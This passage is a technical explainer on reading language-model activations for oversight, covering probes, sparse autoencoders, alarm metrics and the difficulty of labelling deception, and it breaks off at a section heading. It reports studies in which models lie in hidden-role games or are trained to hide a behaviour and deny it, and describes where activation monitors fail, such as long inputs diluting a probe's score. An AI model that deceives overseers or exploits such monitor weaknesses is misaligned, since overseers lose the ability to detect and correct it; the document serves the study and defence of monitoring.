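# Using Signals from Inside Language Models in Operational Oversight: What They Can Support and What They Cannot

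## What can be read inside a language model, and how oversight uses it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through dozens of processing stages called layers. It then outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Each token has its own list of activations at each layer, usually thousands of numbers long. Anyone who runs the model can record these lists as the model computes them.

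Companies now use a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, for oversight. They search activations for signs of misuse, screen the work of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) and examine new models before release. The company that trains a model is its developer, and the company that runs it in a product or service is its operator; one company is often both. Activations are useful for oversight because some of the information in a model's computation never appears in the text it produces. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they mean, so every method of reading them has to supply an interpretation, and the methods differ a good deal in where that interpretation comes from.

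### One request, read four ways

Suppose a user types, "Write a script that lists every machine on this network still running the old file-server software." A security team would routinely ask for this, and so would an attacker looking for a way in. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses computer security as its test domain because harmful prompts there closely resemble valuable defensive work. They also look somewhat like plain coding requests, which are even more common. The readings below are invented, but they have the form that the real method produces.

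A person cannot make use of the raw activations. At one middle layer, the request becomes about twenty lists of several thousand numbers each, and a list might begin 0.8, 0, −0.35. Researchers at first hoped that each neuron, a single position in such a list, would stand for a single concept, but they soon found that neurons don't, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts in a lay history of the field. A concept tends to correspond to a pattern across many positions. If the list is treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, that pattern is a direction in the space. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that people judge to be associated with a concept, though their judgement can be wrong.

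A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction from a learned dictionary and each a is its strength, with nearly all strengths at zero for any one token. Training rewards a sum that comes close to the original while using few terms. After training, a person or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. For the script request, the active features might be labeled "network administration", "inventories" and "security bypass". The last label is real. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on how the developer Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists it next to "rootkit/backdoor" and "unsafe/risky code patterns".

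When a feature with an alarming label activates, it may mean very little. A label summarises the passages somebody happened to look at, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that performs well can fail when the data change. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) add in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the coverage of SAE features has unpredictable gaps, so the concept an overseer cares about may have no feature.

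A probe starts from the other end, with a property that somebody has already chosen. Its builders collect requests, label each one harmful or harmless, run the model over them, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. In the simplest design, the linear probe, the score for one token is:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To score a whole request, the builder can average w · x over all the tokens before adding b and applying σ. The builder also picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an action, such as withholding the answer or passing the request on for a closer look. If the script request scores 0.31 and the threshold is 0.5, the request goes through. An activation monitor is a probe or feature reading that runs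 on live traffic, with a rule for when it raises an alarm.

The score of 0.31 only places the request relative to the builders' own examples, which cover only the contexts the builders thought of. It is not the probability that the user means harm. A difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it processes in use is called a distribution shift. Even a simple shift can cause problems. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed poorly on inputs that were merely longer than the training examples.

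The newest of the methods returns sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of modified copies of the model under study. One copy takes an activation and writes a description of it. The other gets only the description and has to rebuild the activation, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list comes close to the original. For the script request the description might run: "System administration task, user probably auditing a company network, possible reconnaissance." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the method by the fraction of variance explained:

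FVE = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A value of 0 means the description was no more useful than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect copy. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The text stays readable largely because training starts from summaries that another model wrote.

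Some of the descriptions are false. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the method may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Anyone can catch that error by checking the passage. Anthropic acknowledges that an invented claim about the model's reasoning is harder to verify, so its researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to corroborate them by other means.

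### Watching traffic and investigating a model

These readings have two uses with very different demands. One is continuous monitoring, in which a detector runs on live traffic and software acts on its output without waiting for human review. Cost matters a lot here. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the bill, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type at Anthropic. It is a cascade, in which a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more expensive second stage. When run on real traffic in shadow mode, where its results had no effect on users, the system flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

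The other job is investigation before release. A team examines a limited set of transcripts, often from tests where the model behaved oddly, and uses whatever tools help, including slow ones, to form a hypothesis. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained from inside the model suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to check the training data, where they confirmed the problem by finding translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. Investigators also look for evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested, because good behaviour in a test counts for less if the model has recognised the test.

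Natural-language descriptions suit only the second job for now, because the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Even for that job, the results are mixed. Anthropic had an automated investigator search for a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model for the test. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the descriptions but not the training data behind the motivation, and in less than 3% when it had only other interpretability tools.

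Mistakes also have different consequences in the two jobs. A false alarm on live traffic blocks an innocent user or wastes a reviewer's time, and a poor threshold produces thousands of them. In an investigation, a false lead wastes an afternoon, as long as someone checks it before it goes into a report.

### The layers around an internal reading

No developer relies on activations alone. Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests, though Kramár and colleagues consider current training techniques too fragile to suffice. Text classifiers are models that judge a conversation from its visible text alone, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one for what users send and another for what the model answers. Reviewers, usually other models, can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought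 monitorability* reports that this works far better than watching only actions and final outputs. Access limits restrict who may use a capability and what an agent can reach, for example by confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. People review what the automated layers have flagged and decide what to do about it. Incident response means stopping, containing and disclosing whatever got past the other layers, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it alongside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

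Of the layers of oversight, people in the field currently worry most about chain-of-thought review, which explains much of the interest in activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He adds that OpenAI has reported a less monitorable chain of thought in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, chain-of-thought review will catch less, but it would take separate evidence to show that activation monitors can catch what it misses.

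### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose an operator runs a monitor on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly harmful. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and flags 80 of the harmful ones and 999 of the harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 80%. Some papers instead report the false negative rate, which is the share it misses, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. Even with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the monitor raises about twelve false alarms for every correct one.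 If 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations were harmful, the same monitor at the same threshold would raise 800 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and its precision would be 45%. Precision rises only because harmful conversations are more common, so a precision figure from a test set that is half attacks is almost useless for estimating precision on live traffic.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Because AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, it is useful for comparing monitor designs, but it can't predict how many alarms a team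 will have to handle.

All these figures also depend on whether alarms are counted per message, per conversation or per agent task (the alarm unit). If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1% per message becomes about 18% per twenty-message conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, which is the share of all traffic flagged, rightly or wrongly. The flag rate in the table would be 1.08%. When harmful traffic is rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate, and it gives no information about recall. To test how well the system stops harmful requests, the team had people attack it for more than 1,700 hours. None found a single method that got the system to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that the system resists determined attackers, but it doesn't measure recall for ordinary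 misuse.

### From early probes to production

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the popularity of probes to work from 2015 onwards that tested whether a classifier could recover properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer of a network. The aim was to understand networks rather than to monitor them. By mid-2024 researchers could train SAEs on models with billions of parameters, and OpenAI announced 16 million features in GPT-4, many of which became active with no clear pattern, according to Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks*. Enthusiasm then cooled. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the same model and got different maps, and practical tools built on the maps generally failed to beat simpler methods. Also in 2024, *Activation Monitoring* compared simple probes with strong text classifiers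 and found that the probes were competitive in accuracy and that their errors were uncorrelated with the classifiers' errors, which is a reason to run both. That result applies to the models and attacks of the time. Reports of production use came in 2026. Google DeepMind reported in January that its research had informed probes running in Gemini. In November, Booth wrote in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already used probes as guardrails. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system for monitoring the company's own agents, with activation probes as the bottom layer.

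### What a reading licenses

If the script request had scored 0.93, the score would support only the claim that its activations resemble those the builders saw on requests they had labelled harmful. An operator who withholds the answer also assumes that this request is dangerous, and one who closes the account assumes something about the person. A developer who then writes that its monitoring keeps misuse acceptably low is making an assurance claim, which is a statement, meant for others to rely on, that a system is safe enough or a safeguard effective enough. If the developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, that argument is a safety case. The score alone does not establish any of these further claims.

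Most of the people who are supposed to rely on claims about a model's activations cannot repeat the measurement. A business that rents a closed model can inspect outputs, tool calls and logs, but generally not activations. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a forum post from a group that builds its own probes for openly published models, observes that such a customer has to trust the provider with the activations. With an openly published model, the customer can take the readings itself, but then has to work out what they mean. Both cases raise the question of what anyone may conclude from a reading of a model's activations, and who is in a position to conclude it.

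## Deciding what an internal signal is supposed to show

Before anyone builds a monitor, they need to write down the property it should detect and the decision that depends on it. Suppose an online shop wants to know when its assistant deceives customers who ask about refunds. If an alarm only sends the chat to an employee who looks up the refund, the shop needs to find replies that are probably wrong, and the reason hardly matters. If an alarm would make the shop take the assistant offline as untrustworthy, the shop needs evidence about why the replies are wrong. People would call both "deception monitors", but evidence that is enough to justify the employee's check is far too weak to justify taking the assistant offline.

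### Four possible targets

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes four targets for a monitor: a property of the input, a future behaviour, a property of a completed output, and a causal state. In the shop, the input property might be a complaint about a refund, the future behaviour a promise the assistant is about to make against company policy, the output property a false refund date in a reply, and the causal state an intent to mislead the customer.

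Showing that a signal detects a topic in the input takes the least evidence, since people can label a chat by reading it and settle most disputes by rereading it. The builders still have to test the monitor on chats that only resemble the target, such as those that mention refunds in passing when the topic is refunds, because a probe can score well by detecting a handful of words.

To build a monitor that predicts a behaviour, the builders have to let the model continue and record what it does. They must take the reading before the behaviour starts, or the monitor will be detecting the behaviour instead of predicting it. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same chat may end in a forbidden promise on one run and not on the next, which makes one run per chat a poor guide. An accurate forecast does not by itself show that the model has a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026)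 warns that information in a model's activations about later events in a story may reflect anticipation or may simply be useful for predicting the current words. Similarly, an angry customer makes an over-generous reply more likely whether or not anything in the model represents that reply yet. A forecast is enough to raise an alarm, but to show planning, researchers would have to change the information inside the model and see a change in both the later event and the text that prepares for it.

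Labelling a property of the finished output often requires a fact from outside the conversation. Nobody can tell from the chat alone whether the shop sent a refund on 3 May, so the labels have to come from the shop's ledger. For code, the outside fact can be a set of tests. A side experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses one such property, whether code passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

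Intent to deceive is the hardest target because there is no record to check it against. A model might give the same false date because it misread a record, the record was wrong, the shop told it to give that date, or it was trying to get rid of the customer. Evidence for intent has to rule out the innocent explanations, which means finding out what the model treats as true and what its reply is meant to achieve.

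Evidence for one of these targets is not evidence for another, and Gao explicitly forbids strengthening a result by renaming its target once the experiment is over. For example, a probe that separates chats about lying from chats about other things is a topic detector, even if it is labeled a deception probe.

### A feature's label is a hypothesis

This problem is acute for sparse autoencoder features, because people label a feature after it has been learned and base the label on the passages that activate it most strongly. A monitor with a moderate threshold will mostly raise alarms on passages that activate the feature more weakly, which perhaps nobody has read.

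A feature can fail to match its label by activating on unrelated text, as the "God" feature might. It can also fail because of splitting, in which the autoencoder divides what people regard as one concept among several narrower features. Barez and colleagues list splitting among the known failure modes of the method, along with absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. GemmaScope, a set of features that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma models, has separate entries for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". It isn't obvious which of these a shop should watch, or whether any of the four would activate on a false refund date.

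Features labelled as related to deception can also stay inactive when a model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game of hidden roles. Each model received an invented game history in which it was secretly the leader of one team, and the other players demanded to know its side. It could admit the truth and probably lose, or lie and possibly win. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers examined GemmaScope features during the lies and found that the four features above were inactive in most examples. Only one feature, about secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. They then turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and it still lied. Turning down a feature labelled with bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so adjusting features could change what the model said.

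This work is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 games per model. The result could mean that the labels are bad, or that the model was playing a part in a game, as the prompt invited it to. In the second case, it's less clear that a deception feature should have activated at all. In either case, an operator would be wrong to treat an inactive "deception" feature as a sign of honesty.

The same team got better results with a different method. It gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and, without starting from feature labels, looked for the features that best separated the prompts where the model made the trade from those where it refused. The best ones had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may be useful predictors in that setting, but their labels describe trading, so they are weak evidence that the features represent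 the model's ethics.

### Information that is present and information that is used

If a probe predicts the right property on new cases, the information is decodable, meaning that it is present in the activations. The model still might not use it to produce its answer.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes two classic responses to this problem. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe itself. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same every time the word appears, and trains a probe on these labels as well. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe reaches 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one, most of its success could come from its own capacity to memorise.

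Elazar and colleagues used a more direct method in 2021, called amnesic probing. They removed the directions that a linear classifier could use to recover the property, let the model continue from the altered activations, and measured how its behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. They found that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

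The mismatch can go in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from activations at the objects' positions, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

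Tiwari and colleagues studied this question in a setting close to deception monitoring. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly on purpose. They then ranked autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with an existing truth probe, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model between its two answers. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

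They then deleted features and checked how many of the model's answers changed. Deleting features that ranked high in both rankings changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. When the team chose features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap was much smaller, with 12.2% of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. So the probe-only features did affect the answers. The experiment shows more firmly that nobody can tell from a probe's weights alone which parts of it affect the model's answers.

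It also shows that the results of an intervention still need interpretation. In a run with 800 statements, deleting shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The deletion had removed something that favoured the answer "True", and it did not make the model more accurate. Interventions can also damage unrelated computation, so the study included random deletions as a control and a check that the model still gave valid answers. These results come from one model giving one-word answers.

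A signal used as an alarm has to keep predicting the property in the cases where the monitor is used, whether or not the model itself uses that signal. But a developer who says "we can see the model deciding to lie" is making a claim about what causes the behaviour, and probe accuracy alone can't support that claim.

### Three levels of claim, and eight things to fix

Gao sets out how far a predictive result can carry an operator as three levels of claim, each of which needs everything below it.

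The lowest level is an accessible representation. A probe provides evidence for this if its builders fixed its design during development and it still ranks positive cases above negative ones on new data. A good AUROC can establish this much.

To show restricted predictive value, the builders give a strong detector everything visible at the same moment except the activations, then show that adding the activations improves its predictions. The improvement must hold up when uncertainty is estimated with related cases grouped together, since ten chats about one lost parcel are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Gao calls the value "restricted" because it holds against that detector and might vanish against a better one.

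The level an operator needs is a valid alarm policy. It requires a fixed rule for turning readings into alarms, a threshold set on independent data, measured error rates, enough positive cases to test on, and a check that the calibration data resemble live traffic. It also requires the operator to state the consequences of errors. None of the four monitors that Gao audited reached this level.

A valid alarm policy does not guarantee that acting on the alarms helps. Gao treats that as a separate question, citing work in which a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful when the predictor's warnings led to interventions.

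A claim at any level also has to specify eight things, which Gao calls the fields of a contract. The shop's entries in this table are invented:

| Field | What it fixes | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property to detect | The reply contains a false statement about a refund |
| Observability | What a detector without activations could see at that moment | The shop's instructions, the chat and the results of database lookups |
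| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | All chats about the same order |
| Timing | When the monitor takes its reading | After the model writes the reply, before the customer sees it |
| Unit | What one alarm counts against | One conversation |
| Comparator | The rival detector, with its data and computing budget | A text classifier trained on the same chats |
| Calibration | The independent cases and the rule that set the threshold | Correct chats from a later month, with a limit of 1% false alarms |
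| Cost | Delay, memory, review time and the harm done by intervening | Three minutes of an employee's time, and a customer who waits |

Changing an entry changes the claim. If the shop moves the reading to before the model writes the reply, the reading now predicts future behaviour, and the old test results no longer apply unless the shop can show that the difference doesn't matter. The same goes for a monitor tested on single messages and then used to stop whole conversations. Gao says the statistical ingredients are old, but listing them together makes it hard to leave one out unnoticed.

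### What activations can add to visible text

The comparator is on the list partly because of a common belief that activations reveal something hidden from anyone who reads the text. Gao gives a short argument against the general form of this belief. Let O be everything visible at the moment of the reading, including the instructions, the chat so far and any results from tools. A model with fixed weights computes its activations A from O by a fixed procedure f, so A = f(O). It follows that

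I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here Y is the property to detect, and the conditional mutual information on the left-hand side measures how much knowing A improves a prediction of Y for someone who already knows O. The improvement is zero because anyone with O could in principle run f and obtain A. Any alarm rule h(A) based on activations is also a rule based on the text, h(f(O)), so the best possible text rule is at least as good as the best possible activation rule. This holds even though the model samples its words at random, because the words already sampled are part of O.

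The rules covered by "best possible" include running the whole language model again on the text and applying the probe, which no ordinary text classifier can do. So probes can still be useful in practice. They add little delay. In a speed test on a model with about 7 billion parameters, Gao found that recording one layer added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% to a batch of eight, though this left out the time taken by the probe itself. Probes are also fast enough to give a reading before the model writes or does anything. And a small classifier with a limited number of examples may predict better from activations than from text, because the activations already contain much of the language model's interpretation of the text. Gao still asks for a comparison at equal compute, or a curve showing how accuracy grows with more data, before anyone claims that a probe is more efficient.

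The argument also depends on O being complete. If a reviewer can't see the shop's instructions to the assistant, or the reasoning the model wrote before its reply, the activations may well hold information that the reviewer lacks. Gao requires the claim to state any such omission. A reader who has one transcript and no experience of the model may also have no way to infer a habit it acquired in training, which is in the weights and so in f. The argument is consistent with this, and shows only that a probe's success doesn't by itself prove that the model was hiding something.

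### Who can label deception?

The discussion so far assumes that someone can sort the test cases correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label for intent to deceive. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and other falsehoods without that purpose.

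The first difficulty Smith and colleagues raise is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. In their example, a model was trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The model may have been planning to conceal its bias, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it had learned a habit of phrasing with no plan behind it. To find out, researchers have to vary what the other party knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

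Role-play also makes it hard to decide what counts as deception. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, adding stage directions about its own posture and steady gaze. MASK would score the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real. When they asked it to guess who would write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher. Probes can inherit this problem from their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play. The label such a probe learns is closer to whether the model was told to deceive than to whether it set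 out to do so.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this under normal questioning, whereas models given MASK personas almost always dropped them after one request to stop role-playing. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, then Gemini was being honest when it falsely said "I am Qwen".

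On this practical account of belief, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. Observers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food, and work out its belief from its action. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are uncertain. A chatbot also acts only by making statements, so when two of its statements conflict, observers have no other behaviour to show them which one it believes.

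Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that each helps without being enough:

- Researchers can label deception from the chain of thought when a model writes out its plan to deceive. The labels are sound, but a detector that only recognises written plans would look perfect on them.
- They can train a model to hold a belief and deny it, but then have to check that the belief took hold.
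- They can study agents at realistic tasks. Actions give better evidence than talk, though there are more rival explanations for them.
- They can train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises. It might, but without good examples of strategic deception nobody can test whether it has.
- They can aim at statements the model believes to be false and leave intent out of it. This covers more cases and is easier to produce, but it still depends on knowing the model's beliefs.

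A researcher who works on lie detection defends the last of these in the LessWrong discussion of *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The researcher accepts the difficulties and says they have slowed their own work, but argues that we can measure whether a model believes many factual statements, and that detecting statements it believes false would be valuable in itself. Another commenter questions the idea of "only role-playing", because a language model may not have a real self to return to in the sense that a human actor does. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop the part if the stakes became real. Operators have good reason to take this objection seriously, since an assistant that is playing a part can still mislead a customer.

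Later experiments support the concern about labels. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from models under pressure to contradict what they had said when asked neutrally. A stronger model reviewed the labels with full background information and changed about 25% of them. The team then trained models to answer whether they had lied. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, and 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. They judged transcripts rather than activations, so these scores don't measure how well probes perform, but a probe trained on the same labels would inherit the same labeling errors.

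In *Did You Lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get the labels right before testing detectors. They surveyed seven families of models that other groups had trained to misbehave, and for most of them found only limited evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. They then trained 13 models that reason about a hidden behaviour in the chain of thought and deny it in the answer. They checked the models' beliefs with new tasks that required the belief without asking about it. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5. When models lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors' median score was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the specially trained models, two activation probes fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A detector that read the chain of thought stayed at 0.82, but the test was almost bound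 to favour it because the team had used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs.

Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity that better data won't remove. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher must show that it believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets will therefore overrepresent lies that someone has a way to detect. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that a lie detector could be one of several useful tools in an investigation, from a strong hope, that it could support high-confidence claims about what an uncooperative model believes. Given their results, the weak hope remains plausible, but current methods can't fulfil the strong one.

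Even with perfect labels, there may be no single thing to detect. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* asks how a description of what a system intends relates to the steps it computes, and the relationship may not be simple. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect them, yet the program may contain nothing that represents "discovered attack", because its search produces each move separately. Deception in a language model could be similar, with no shared feature for a probe to find.

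### A "deception" feature in a customer-service chat

In an invented chat with the shop's assistant, a customer writes, "Your last agent lied to me. Where is my refund?" The assistant looks up the order and replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. We sent your refund on 3 May." A feature labelled "deception" activates strongly on the word "lied" and stays active through the reply.

These conclusions follow, the last two only if the shop has done the work they mention:

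- The model's activations contain a large amount of that feature at those points in the chat.
- Deception is probably a topic of the chat, if the label has held up on similar chats. Here the customer's own words say as much.
- The chat is worth an employee's time, if the shop has measured that chats with this feature active contain false refund statements more often than others do.

These do not:

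- The refund date is false. The ledger can settle that, and it is better evidence than any feature.
- The previous agent lied. The customer says so, and the model has processed the accusation.
- The feature influenced the reply. To test this, the shop would have to suppress the feature, run the chat again, and compare the result with suppressing random features.
- The assistant believes that the refund went out on some other day. It may be repeating exactly what the database returned.
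- The assistant intends to mislead the customer.
- Chats in which the feature stays inactive are honest.

Suppose the employee checks the ledger and finds that the refund went out on 9 May. The shop should correct the false reply, but the assistant may have misread the record or received a wrong one. The shop can check what the database returned. If it returned the right date, the shop can rerun the chat many times with small changes, such as having the customer mention that they have a bank statement open. If the assistant gives the right date to customers who can check it and the wrong date to those who can't, that behaviour is the shop's first real evidence of something worse than a mistake.

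## Choosing and building the detector

Once an operator has written down what an alarm should mean, it can choose among three kinds of detector. The first uses SAE features, either a single feature whose label matches the target or several combined by a written rule or a small classifier. The second is a probe trained directly on the activations. The third is a text classifier, which doesn't use the activations. It can be a general-purpose model given written instructions (a prompted model) or a smaller model trained further on labelled examples (a fine-tuned model).

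| Detector | Labels needed to build it | Cost of each check | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | None to train the SAE, some to pick the feature | Low | The feature's label and the passages that activate it |
| Several features combined | Enough to pick the features and set the rule or weights | Low | Which features were active |
| Probe | Hundreds to thousands of examples | Very low | A score |
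| Prompted model | None | High, because a second large model has to process all the text | A written reason, if the instructions ask for one |
| Fine-tuned model | Usually more than a probe needs | In between, depending on the model's size | A score |

The operator still needs labelled cases for testing, whichever kind of detector it picks. Accuracy is harder to put in a table because it depends on the task and on how much work the builders put into the detector they use for comparison.

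### Building a probe, step by step

Builders start by collecting and labelling text. To detect misuse, they need attacks, ordinary traffic and hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous breach happened. A probe will use any difference between the harmful and harmless examples, including accidental ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing in which the ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. A probe trained on it can score well by checking the last character. Builders also have to keep examples related to the training data out of the test set. When Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts out of short harmful requests, they threw away 1,711 of 2,147 because the same requests appeared in the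 training data.

Next they run the model over each text and save its activations to disk, usually from one layer near the middle. They can then try many probe designs without running the model again. Storing activations becomes impractical with more layers, and Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe reads every layer, recommend recomputing them during training instead. Long texts are a problem even at one layer. If each token has 4,000 numbers of two bytes each, a 900,000-token prompt takes up 7.2 gigabytes.

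Then comes the fitting. For each example, p is the probe's score, and the label ℓ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the average of this loss:

loss = −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

A harmful example adds 0.11 to the total loss if the probe scores it 0.9, and 2.3 if the probe scores it 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few thousand examples, a probe can memorise its training set. Builders therefore usually penalise large weights and test the probe on held-out examples.

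A text of n tokens produces n token scores, s₁ to sₙ, where each is w · x for that token. The builders have to pool these into one score, and the two simplest ways are:

mean pooling: p = σ((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n + b)

maximum pooling: p = σ(max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) + b)

The choice of pooling method matters a great deal for long texts. In the invented example below, b is 0 and the threshold is 0.5, so the probe raises an alarm whenever the pooled score is above zero. Ordinary tokens score −2, and each token in a ten-token harmful passage scores 8. The last column shows a compromise that averages the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

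| Text | Mean | Maximum | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, including the harmful passage | 3.0 (alarm) | 8 (alarm) | 8 (alarm) |
| 1,000 tokens, including the same passage | −1.9 (no alarm) | 8 (alarm) | 8 (alarm) |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which happens to score 3 | −2.0 (no alarm) | 3 (alarm) | −1.5 (no alarm) |

The short message has 10 tokens that score 8 and 10 that score −2, so its mean score is 3. The long document has 10 tokens that score 8 and 990 that score −2, so its mean is −1.9, and the probe misses a passage it would have caught in the short message. Using the maximum token score would catch the passage in both, but it also lets one odd token trigger an alarm, and longer texts contain more odd tokens. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a spuriously high score, and these chances are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens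 triggers a false alarm about 0.1% of the time. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens triggers one about 59% of the time.

### The Gemini probes

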